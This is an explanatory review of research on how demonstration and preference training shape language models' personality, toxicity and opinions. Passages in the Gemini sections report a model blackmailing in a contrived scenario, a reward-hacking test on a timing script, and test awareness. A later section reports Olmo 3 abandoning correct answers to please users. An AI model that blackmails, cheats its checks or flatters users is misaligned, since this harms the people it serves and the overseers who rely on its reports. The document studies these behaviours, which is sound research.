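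The mix for Tülu 3 is more varied. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists public SFT, DPO and final checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Puro-2B* (2026), which reuses part of the mix, names its sources. Paid writers wrote the answers in No Robots, and volunteers wrote those in OpenAssistant and Aya. Other sources include WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and several sets of synthetic mathematics and code.

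Olmo 3 Instruct inherited many of these sources. Its 2,152,112 demonstration prompts include 302,406 from WildChat and only 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Aya, FLAN and OpenAssistant, the main sources with human-written answers, together supply about 9% of the prompts. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so a WildChat prompt written by a real person in 2023 may be paired with an answer from a model released two years later.

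The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct started from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, rather than from the base model. At the 7-billion-parameter size, that checkpoint had already trained on about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 also answered the prompts taken from OpenAssistant, replacing the volunteers' original answers. A comparison of the Olmo 3 base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of demonstrations with different teachers.

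OLMo 2 is simpler in this respect. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) followed the Tülu 3 recipe and released the training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

### Do different writers produce different models?

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an earlier study of open instruction data, comes close to testing whether different demonstrations give the same base model different profiles, but it measures toxicity, not personality. The researchers tuned each model on a single dataset and counted how often it produced toxic text about demographic groups. The table gives the results for one set of models.

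| Demonstrations | Who wrote the answers | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees of the software company Databricks | 72.1% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 39.2% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.5% |

The models tuned on human answers were far more toxic than those tuned on answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4. This is probably because the human answers, written by Databricks employees and volunteers, included fewer examples of an assistant declining a nasty request, so tuning on them did less to change what the base model would write anyway. The answers themselves are unlikely to have been hateful.

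The two Alpaca rows are the most informative. *Nile-Chat* (2025), an Egyptian Arabic model that reuses the Tülu data, describes GPT4-Alpaca as GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts. So the prompts are essentially the same, and changing the teacher cut toxic outputs from 63% to 4%. OpenAI had trained both teachers with RLHF, so a preference-trained teacher doesn't guarantee a well-mannered student, and the choice of teacher and the content of its answers also matter.

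The base model matters too. In another set of models from the same study, the one tuned on OpenAssistant produced toxic text only 5.2% of the time. Ivison and colleagues found that the data also has less effect in larger models. They compared the Tülu 2 mix with the older Tülu 1 mix, which relied less on answers from chat models. The newer mix reduced toxic outputs from 39.9% to 7.0% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 18.7% to 1.7% in the 13-billion-parameter version. At 70 billion parameters, less than 1% of outputs were toxic with either mix.

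Toxicity is closer to the Dark Triad than to agreeableness, and a model can avoid hateful text while being quite cold. Still, these results support the part of the demonstration account that says the choice of demonstrations can greatly change how a small model behaves when the base model is held fixed and there is no preference training.

An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues suggests that chatbot transcripts are an important part of the data. They started with a mix of 100,000 demonstrations and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding WildChat, a set of conversations with ChatGPT or GPT-4.1, raised the model's score from 5.8 to 19.2 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended questions. With any of the other additions, such as mathematics, code or safety, the score stayed between 4.9 and 6.8. The score reflects accuracy and detail as well as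 manner, so the increase isn't a measure of warmth. But it suggests that the qualities that score well in a chat answer came mainly from the chatbot transcripts.

### Preference training at one remove

The teacher models' training makes it harder to tell which stage produces the profile. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as RLHF-trained models. If RLHF made GPT-4 agreeable, a student model that learns to imitate GPT-4 through SFT may acquire a manner that preference training first created.

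The mathematics of the two methods shows how this could happen. In RLHF, training pushes the teacher towards answers with a high reward $r(x,y)$, and a penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps it near its reference model $\pi_0$. The best possible result of that trade-off is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The student then trains on answers drawn from $\pi_T$. With enough data, its SFT loss is lowest when its own probabilities equal the teacher's:

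$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_T(y \mid x)$$

The student's target therefore includes the reward term, although the student never sees a reward or a rejected answer.

Suppose the teacher, before RLHF, gives a panicking presenter a warm reply half the time and a blunt one half the time. If the reward model scores the warm reply higher by $2\beta$, the odds of a warm reply after RLHF are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the teacher's replies are warm. A student that learns from those replies will also be warm about 88% of the time. Anyone who tests the student before and after SFT will attribute the whole shift to demonstrations. That correctly describes the student's training, but the demonstrations were mostly warm because of the teacher's RLHF.

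To measure the inherited part, we would need to train the same base model twice on the same prompts. One version would learn from the teacher's answers after preference training, and the other from answers by the teacher's own SFT checkpoint:

$$\Delta_{\text{inherited}} = s(\text{student of preference-trained teacher}) - s(\text{student of SFT-only teacher})$$

The Tülu 2 result doesn't rule out that much of the model's agreeableness was inherited from models trained on preferences. Lee and colleagues found that nearly all of Tülu 2's change in agreeableness on TRAIT came at SFT, but they had only one SFT checkpoint, and about 65% of its demonstrations came from OpenAI models. The result shows that a model can acquire the profile without a preference stage of its own, but not that the profile could have arisen if nobody had ever trained a model on preferences.

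The results for Mistral are no more decisive. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all of Mistral's demonstrations, but the base model was already so agreeable that they may not have made it more so.

### Selection within the demonstration stage

Preferences can also enter SFT without a teacher model. To train Llama 2 Chat, Touvron and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one a reward model scores highest, much as it would on a demonstration. They used only this method for the first four rounds of RLHF, then added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

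Touvron and colleagues sampled these answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller Chat models trained on the larger model's selected answers, which they describe as a form of distillation. The Llama 2 Chat that Lee and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, so part of its "preference training" was imitating a bigger model. This step resembles SFT in its loss function, but it is preference training in the source of its information, because human comparisons decided which answers the model would imitate.

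Other projects used milder forms of selection. OpenAssistant's volunteers rated one another's answers, and Ivison and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring path through each conversation for Tülu 2. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes over the data and used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues chose among candidate SFT checkpoints for Olmo 3 partly by "vibe tests", asking the models questions and informally judging the replies. All of these SFT checkpoints reflect to some degree what people preferred or reward models scored highly, so the label "SFT only" describes how they were trained more accurately than where their manner came from.

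### Gemini after SFT alone

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported an unusually direct comparison of SFT with everything that follows it. The researchers took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them on Gemini's own SFT data. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had gone through the later stages as well. The comparison covered four groups of tests:

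- **Alignment dilemmas.** A judge model recorded how often each model made the wrong decision in a single-prompt scenario, and how often it seemed aware of being in a test.
- **Safety.** The researchers measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts and unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts that only looked harmful.
- **Reward hacking.** Each model had to speed up a program while a timing script that it wasn't allowed to edit measured the result. A judge looked for any form of cheating.
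- **Ordinary use.** Judge models looked for a list of behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio.

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results on these tests. The researchers had expected otherwise, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They now plan to intervene during SFT more often. They warn that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

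This is stronger evidence about large current models than anything from Llama 2 or Mistral. The test on users' prompts is closer to ordinary behaviour than a questionnaire is, although the team cautions that many of the judges' positive results on that test are probably false. But the tests didn't measure agreeableness or any other Big Five trait, so a model could become noticeably warmer during reinforcement learning while still refusing the same requests and cheating equally often.

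Inheritance also complicates this comparison. A follow-up by the same team traces some of Gemini's traits to the teacher model used to produce its SFT data. The team concludes that once developers have given a teacher some behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning, they can pass it on to later models more easily. So SFT may account for nearly all of a new Gemini's behaviour partly because it passes on what an older Gemini learned through reinforcement learning.

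### Why filtering the demonstrations often fails

If SFT passes on unwanted traits, an obvious remedy is to delete the demonstrations that show them. Google DeepMind's team found that this works surprisingly poorly, and investigated three traits that Gemini acquires at SFT and that the Olmo 3 SFT model lacks:

| Trait | How the team measured it |
|---|---|
| Negative emotion | They repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10 |
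| Date confusion | They asked for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counted replies that doubted the date |
| Blackmail | They put the model in a contrived scenario with an opportunity for blackmail and counted how often it took it |

The team first tested whether the traits came from the prompts, the answers or the base model. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four datasets from them. One kept the original answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Each of the other three used new answers from one model: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretraining-only Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset.

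Blackmail and date confusion persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the other models. Since the prompts and the base model were the same, the teacher's answers must have caused the difference. But the student did not match its teacher exactly, showing less date confusion and more blackmail.

Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which teacher wrote the answers. The pretrained model also seemed to matter, since Olmo's base model scored much lower than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data. Negative emotion is the closest of the three traits to neuroticism, so a calm teacher may not always produce a calm student.

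The filtering experiments either swapped the answers to a suspicious group of prompts or deleted the group. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for the group and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce either trait, and using Olmo's for the group and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But deleting the group and keeping Gemini's answers everywhere else left the trait almost unchanged.

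The team reports the same pattern from an earlier attempt to filter negative emotion out of Gemini's own SFT data. They suggest that when examples of a behaviour are removed, related behaviour in the remaining examples "leaks in" to take its place. Replacing an answer, rather than removing it, shows the model what to do.

Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, fewer than 1% of the total, raised the blackmail rate in a model that otherwise trained on Olmo's answers. These prompts came from a safety dataset and at least one of the two models had refused them, so they had no obvious connection with blackmail. Date confusion, by contrast, rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers when the team mixed the two sources at random.

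The team began with seven possible explanations. The next table shows how each fares for blackmail and date confusion.

| Possible explanation | How it fits the results |
|---|---|
| The model generalizes from mild examples that the filter missed | Still plausible |
| The remaining answers imply a character who would also have the trait | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning: a teacher passes on traits through unrelated data because both models began with the same weights | Unlikely, because these two models began with different weights |
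| The data teach the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The demonstrations don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining | Doesn't fit, because the trait depended on the teacher when the prompts were the same |
| Certain prompts cause odd generalization whoever answers them | Doesn't fit, for the same reason |
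| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the demonstrations contain | Doesn't fit, because other teachers' answers removed it |

The second explanation is a version of Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. The smooth rise in date confusion gives it mild support, but the experiments don't distinguish it from ordinary generalization. The team calls its results preliminary and notes that Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

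For negative emotion, gaps in the demonstrations are still a possible explanation. Tice and colleagues suspect a similar gap in their own chat training, which used Olmo 3's demonstrations and preference method and made their best-behaved model behave slightly worse. They point out that Olmo 3's safety examples mostly concern misuse and toxic content, while their test was about deception and power-seeking.

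The Tülu 2 demonstrations could have contributed to agreeableness even though Lee and colleagues' classifier gave very few of them that label, since Gemini picked up blackmail from answers that contained none. If someone deleted the most considerate answers from the data and the model stayed agreeable, that wouldn't rule out the demonstrations as a source either. Replacing those answers with neutral ones would be a better test.

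### The missing comparison

To find out whether human demonstrations alone can produce the profile, researchers would need to give a trait test to a chat model trained on conversational answers that all came from people. Lee and colleagues didn't include such a model, and the nearest cases elsewhere are poor substitutes.

OpenAI's text-davinci-001 was trained on other models' outputs as well as human demonstrations. Google's Flan-PaLM wasn't trained on a chat model's outputs, but its FLAN tasks contain little conversation. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure personality traits in their LIMA model.

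The materials for a proper test are public. Researchers could take the prompts from OpenAssistant or No Robots and prepare three sets of answers, with one set keeping the original human answers and the other two generated by the Tülu 3 SFT and Tülu 3 DPO checkpoints. They could then train the same base model on each set and run TRAIT with several templates. The difference between the models trained on the two Tülu sets would estimate how much of the profile a model picks up from its teacher's preference training, at least for DPO. The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint isn't a pure control, because it learned from ChatGPT's answers itself, so the model trained on the human answers would be the most important of the three. If it scored as high on agreeableness as the others, human-written answers would be enough to produce the trait. If it stayed close to the base model, Tülu 2's agreeable manner would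 look much more likely to have come from ChatGPT.

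## Why does preference training often leave the profile unchanged?

Tülu 2 scored 76.0 for agreeableness on TRAIT after SFT and 75.4 after DPO. The better answers in the preference data may have been no more agreeable than the worse ones, so training on them would not have changed the trait. The training may also have changed the model too little, because both RLHF and DPO penalize a model for moving away from its SFT checkpoint. Both explanations follow from a formula that the two methods share.

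### The reward and the penalty

In RLHF, training searches for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer that the model writes. The probability of that answer is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ under the reference model, which is normally the SFT checkpoint. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference:

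$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and large when the new model often writes answers that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a high $\beta$ keeps the model close to its SFT checkpoint.

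Lambert derives the best possible model in a few steps. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns that average into another KL divergence, this time between the model and a reweighted copy of the reference, plus a term that training can't affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The optimum $\pi^*$ is therefore the reweighted copy itself, as in the earlier formula for a preference-trained teacher. Written as a ratio, it is

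$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The normalizing factor $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. RLHF multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards.

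Suppose an SFT model gives a panicking presenter a warm reply with probability 0.90 and a curt one with probability 0.10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model scores the replies equally, the odds of a warm reply stay at 9 to 1. If it scores the warm reply 0.1 higher, the odds rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, to 24.5 to 1, and the probability of a warm reply becomes 0.96. If it scores the curt reply 0.1 higher, the odds fall to 3.3 to 1 and the probability to 0.77, so the model still usually gives the warm reply despite its lower score.

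The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$.

| Reward advantage | Warm reply, β = 1 | Warm reply, β = 0.1 | Warm reply, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 for the warm reply | 0.91 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 for the curt reply | 0.89 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

A trait can therefore change only if the rewards differ between answers that show it and answers that don't, and the anchor to the reference model is weak enough for that difference to matter. If the rewards don't differ, even the lowest $\beta$ has no effect on the trait.

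In theory, an anchor of $\beta = 0.1$ lets small preferences cause large changes. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward advantage of 0.1 for the warm reply then means that raters choose it 52.5% of the time. If they chose the curt reply 55% of the time, the optimal model would give the two replies about equally often. At 60%, the probability of a warm reply would drop from 0.90 to 0.13. When a trait doesn't change in practice, either the preferences were nearly balanced or training stopped well short of the optimum.

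### Balanced data under SFT and DPO

DPO aims at the same optimum without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula above for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model. $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, and the loss depends only on probabilities that the two language models can supply:

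$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

$y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The margin $m_\theta$ is the model's log odds of giving the chosen answer rather than the rejected one, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model. The loss falls as $m_\theta$ increases relative to $m_{\text{ref}}$.

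DPO on balanced data keeps the probabilities the model had after SFT. Suppose the warm reply is the better answer in half the training pairs and the curt reply in the other half. SFT on the better answers would pull the model towards those proportions, so the probability of a warm reply would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Under DPO, the pushes towards warmth and curtness cancel out, and the probability stays at 0.90. If it had been 0.10 after the SFT stage, DPO would leave it at 0.10.

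Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with opinions. They took survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another, and built eleven training sets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set with SFT. Among the questions on which a model sided with either party, the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99% across the eleven resulting models.

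Liu and colleagues then trained each model again on every mixture. A second round of SFT on data in which 40–60% of the answers were Democratic could bring all eleven models to an even split. But DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and bringing a strongly partisan model back to the middle with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

In separate experiments with three base models, SFT and DPO both usually exaggerated any imbalance in the training data on the questions it covered. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's own answers against one another. The results support the formula's prediction about balanced data, but they don't show how training changes the tone of a written reply, because the task was to pick a numbered option.

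The first stage also had an effect that did not show in the final scores. Some models that leaned Republican after both stages had leaned that way since the first, while others had started out neutral. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of changing the models' answers, some during use and some by altering the weights. These flipped between 0% and 20% of answers in the first group, and between 2% and 36% in the second. All five worked less well on the first group, though this may be because its models held more extreme positions.

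### Opinions during SFT

Real preference data aren't built to be balanced, so researchers have to check whether the preferred and rejected responses differ in a given trait. Bhatia and colleagues did this for opinions by training Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They ran both demonstration and preference training themselves, so they could change the data or the method while keeping the base model fixed.

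Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew these from prompts written by people in 75 countries and used GPT-4o to remove purely factual ones. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then read each answer and assigned probabilities to three stances: support, neutral and oppose. A model's value on topic $T$ is the average probability of each stance $s$:

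$$v_\theta(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on that topic. The scoring seems sound. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and reported 92% agreement with GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers.

The SFT data were either WildChat's ChatGPT conversations or Alpaca's answers from text-davinci-003. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and instead raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

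The WildChat shift happened early. Bhatia and colleagues measure "drift time", the fraction of training steps a stance needs to get close to its highest or lowest point. For the neutral stance it was 0.09, or roughly 540 of about 6,000 steps.

The stances in the data explain the difference between the two models. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions on immigration, so this is good evidence that demonstrations can pass on a teacher model's habits unintentionally.

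### Small changes and the value gap

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 preference pairs from each. They compared PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have most often used for RLHF, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. It trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a fixed margin.

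They conclude that preference training caused little or no drift. The table gives their published changes for UltraFeedback, in the order support, neutral, oppose.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

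"Little or no" is a fair description of only some of these numbers. With 50 questions per topic, the standard error of a stance probability is at most about 0.07, so chance could explain a change of 0.05 but is unlikely to explain one of 0.20 or 0.27. SimPO's increase of 0.18 in support for immigration is also larger than the 0.15 that the researchers treat as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. The changes also show a pattern, since the neutral stance became less likely in all nine cases. The results support a weaker claim, that standard preference training changed opinions less than SFT on WildChat did.

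To explain the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues propose that standard preference data have a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers express much the same values. They measure the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

$$g(x)=\big\lVert\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_w,T)-p(\cdot\mid x,y_l,T)\,\big\rVert_2$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives the chosen answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for support, neutral and oppose, and gives the rejected answer 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The gap between the two answers is 0.14. The gap would reach its maximum, about 1.41, if one answer clearly supported the topic and the other clearly opposed it. Most of the relevant pairs in both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a very small gap.

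This fits the first condition for change, a contrast in the data, and the near-perfect trait balance that Lee and colleagues' classifier found in UltraFeedback. But preference training can still change other qualities when the data has little contrast in one. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO on UltraFeedback raised its share of truthful and informative answers from 56.6% to 69.3%, while its safety score barely changed, from 91.8 to 91.9. UltraFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, so they favour truthful answers, but they don't cover warmth.

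### Widening the gap

If the changes are small because the value gap is narrow, a wide gap should produce large ones. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer 9,453 prompts twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive answer always marked as chosen and one with the opposing answer always marked as chosen.

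On immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's probability of support by 0.53 with the supportive version and its probability of opposition by 0.46 with the opposing version. (The main text labels the 0.46 as support, but the appendix shows it is opposition.) PPO changed the same probabilities by 0.00 and 0.08.

The table averages the appendix figures over all 11 topics. Each cell shows the change in the stance the model was trained towards, first for support and then for opposition.

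| Model and SFT data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | 0.00, +0.05 | +0.42, +0.49 | +0.17, +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | −0.02, +0.01 | +0.44, +0.23 | +0.15, 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | +0.05, +0.36 | +0.11, +0.27 | +0.02, +0.02 |

The DPO results for the two WildChat models strongly support the value-gap explanation. DPO had changed opinions by around 0.1 on UltraFeedback, but it changed them several times as much when the answers in each pair disagreed. So DPO can overwrite what a model learned from demonstrations, at least for opinions and in models of this size.

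The paper's conclusions about the individual methods are less secure. Bhatia and colleagues write that PPO largely preserves the values learned during SFT. This is true of the two WildChat models but not of the Alpaca model, which PPO moved towards opposition by 0.36 on average and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. DPO moved the Alpaca model less with the same data.

The Alpaca results also contain an error. The appendix has separate tables for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, but all the changes in stance are identical in both to two decimal places. Two different models would not produce nearly 200 matching figures by chance, so at least one table must contain the wrong numbers. PPO's large effect may therefore hold for only one of the two models, and we can't be sure which.

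Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strengthens opinions a model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards opinions it doesn't hold. The Qwen averages fit this claim, but for the Llama model trained on WildChat, the shift towards opposition was slightly larger than the shift towards support. Their explanation for the claim is that the training signal is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely. In the standard derivation, however, every pair starts with the same weight because the model and its reference are identical. The weight then depends on how well the model has learned to order that pair.

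### What holds the model in place?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO has the same penalty built into its loss. They used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so DPO's penalty was nominally stronger, yet DPO changed the WildChat models much more. SimPO used no reference model and still changed them less than DPO did.

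The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more likely reason. It was $1\times10^{-5}$ for DPO, 20 times the $5\times10^{-7}$ used for PPO and SimPO, while all three methods used the same batch size and number of passes over the data. Bhatia and colleagues say their DPO settings follow *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, but that paper reports trying three learning rates for DPO, the highest $5\times10^{-6}$, and settling on $5\times10^{-7}$. Lambert also notes that DPO became popular only after people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of an unusually high learning rate.

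The comparison between SFT and preference training has a similar weakness, since the learning rate for SFT was $2\times10^{-5}$, 40 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. SFT may "set" opinions partly because it takes much bigger steps. The finding is still relevant to ordinary chat models, because developers normally use low learning rates in preference training, but the stability comes partly from that choice.

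It could also matter that PPO learns from answers the model writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. If a model hardly ever argues against immigration, PPO has few such arguments to reward. Liu and colleagues similarly explain GRPO's weaker effect by noting that rewards hardly differ when most of a model's sampled answers agree. Lambert describes experiments in which models trained with reinforcement learning tended to stay closer to their starting point than models trained with SFT because they learned from their own answers. The Alpaca result doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because PPO moved a mostly supportive model a long way towards opposition.

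The paper's account of $\beta$ also seems to be reversed for DPO. Bhatia and colleagues correctly write that a large $\beta$ keeps a PPO-trained model near its reference. But they write that a small $\beta$ keeps a DPO-trained model close, and they report that varying $\beta$ confirmed this. The formula for the optimal model is the same for both methods, so a small $\beta$ should let the model move further from its reference in both.

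The passage most likely reverses the effect of $\beta$, though the training runs may have behaved unusually. A short DPO run could give a different result from the formula, because $\beta$ also multiplies each update and a small value might slow training. But Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the updates and largely cancels that factor.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with seven values of $\beta$. They also found that $\beta$ clearly affects how far DPO moves a model from the reference. At the same $\beta$, however, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further than the larger ones.

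They also found that models kept close to their starting point during training responded more strongly to simple features of the data, such as answer length. If the chosen answers are both longer and slightly kinder, a model that can't change much may mainly learn to write longer answers.

The anchor may also be weaker than it looks when raters always agree. If every pair favours the warm reply, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two answers, so $\beta$ doesn't set a stopping point. The final model then depends on the number of steps and the learning rate.

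According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Moskvoretskii and colleagues nevertheless found that this stage hardly changed the effects of their persona vectors.

Evidence from finished model families suggests that habits from SFT tend to persist through later training, although not always at the same strength. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that Tülu 3 had picked up from its demonstrations. During DPO and RLVR, some became stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but they generally didn't disappear. Google DeepMind also reported similar safety results for SFT-only and production Gemini models, which is consistent with this finding.

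### From opinions to personality

The formula applies to any feature of an answer, so if preference data have a low contrast in agreeableness, training on them should leave that trait largely unchanged, just as a low contrast in stance leaves an opinion largely unchanged. Research on political stances can't show whether preference data do have a low contrast in agreeableness.

A stance is mostly about what an answer recommends, while agreeableness in conversation is largely about how the model treats the user. A model can oppose the death penalty kindly or rudely, and it can be warm while explaining a spreadsheet, which involves no political stance. Preference training could therefore make a model much friendlier without changing its scores on the 550 questions.

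The neutral stance is especially hard to interpret as a trait. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the 0.38 shift towards neutrality may therefore be a learned habit of refusing. Refusing to discuss immigration could reflect caution, but it isn't obviously agreeable, and many users would find it unhelpful. The fall in neutrality after training on UltraFeedback, whose ratings reward helpful answers, might mean that the models refused less often.

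The most serious problem is that the gap in manner may be wider than the gap in values. Bhatia and colleagues observe that most preference pairs differ in style, including length and tone. They treat tone as a surface feature, but it is close to what a study of personality aims to measure. Two answers can have a stance gap of zero and still differ greatly in warmth, as the two replies to the panicking presenter do. The trait balance reported by Lee and colleagues is more direct evidence that UltraFeedback has little contrast in agreeableness, but their classifier may have missed differences in courtesy.

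Tülu 2's stable profile is what we would expect from nearly balanced data, a low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint. Zephyr's higher neuroticism after DPO shows that these protections can fail. One possible reason is that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, but lowers the rejected one more. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to kinds of answers that are found among neither the chosen nor the rejected ones. If so, developers could not foresee the change by inspecting the pairs.

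An agreeable behaviour may grow even without a visible contrast. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in to users' opinions more than twice as often after DPO as after SFT.

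## Which agreeable behaviours does preference training change?

DPO made Olmo 3 much more likely to abandon correct answers, but it barely changed Tülu 2's agreeableness score on TRAIT. The two results involve different behaviours as well as different models. TRAIT counts considerate advice as agreeable, whereas abandoning a correct answer to please the user is sycophancy.

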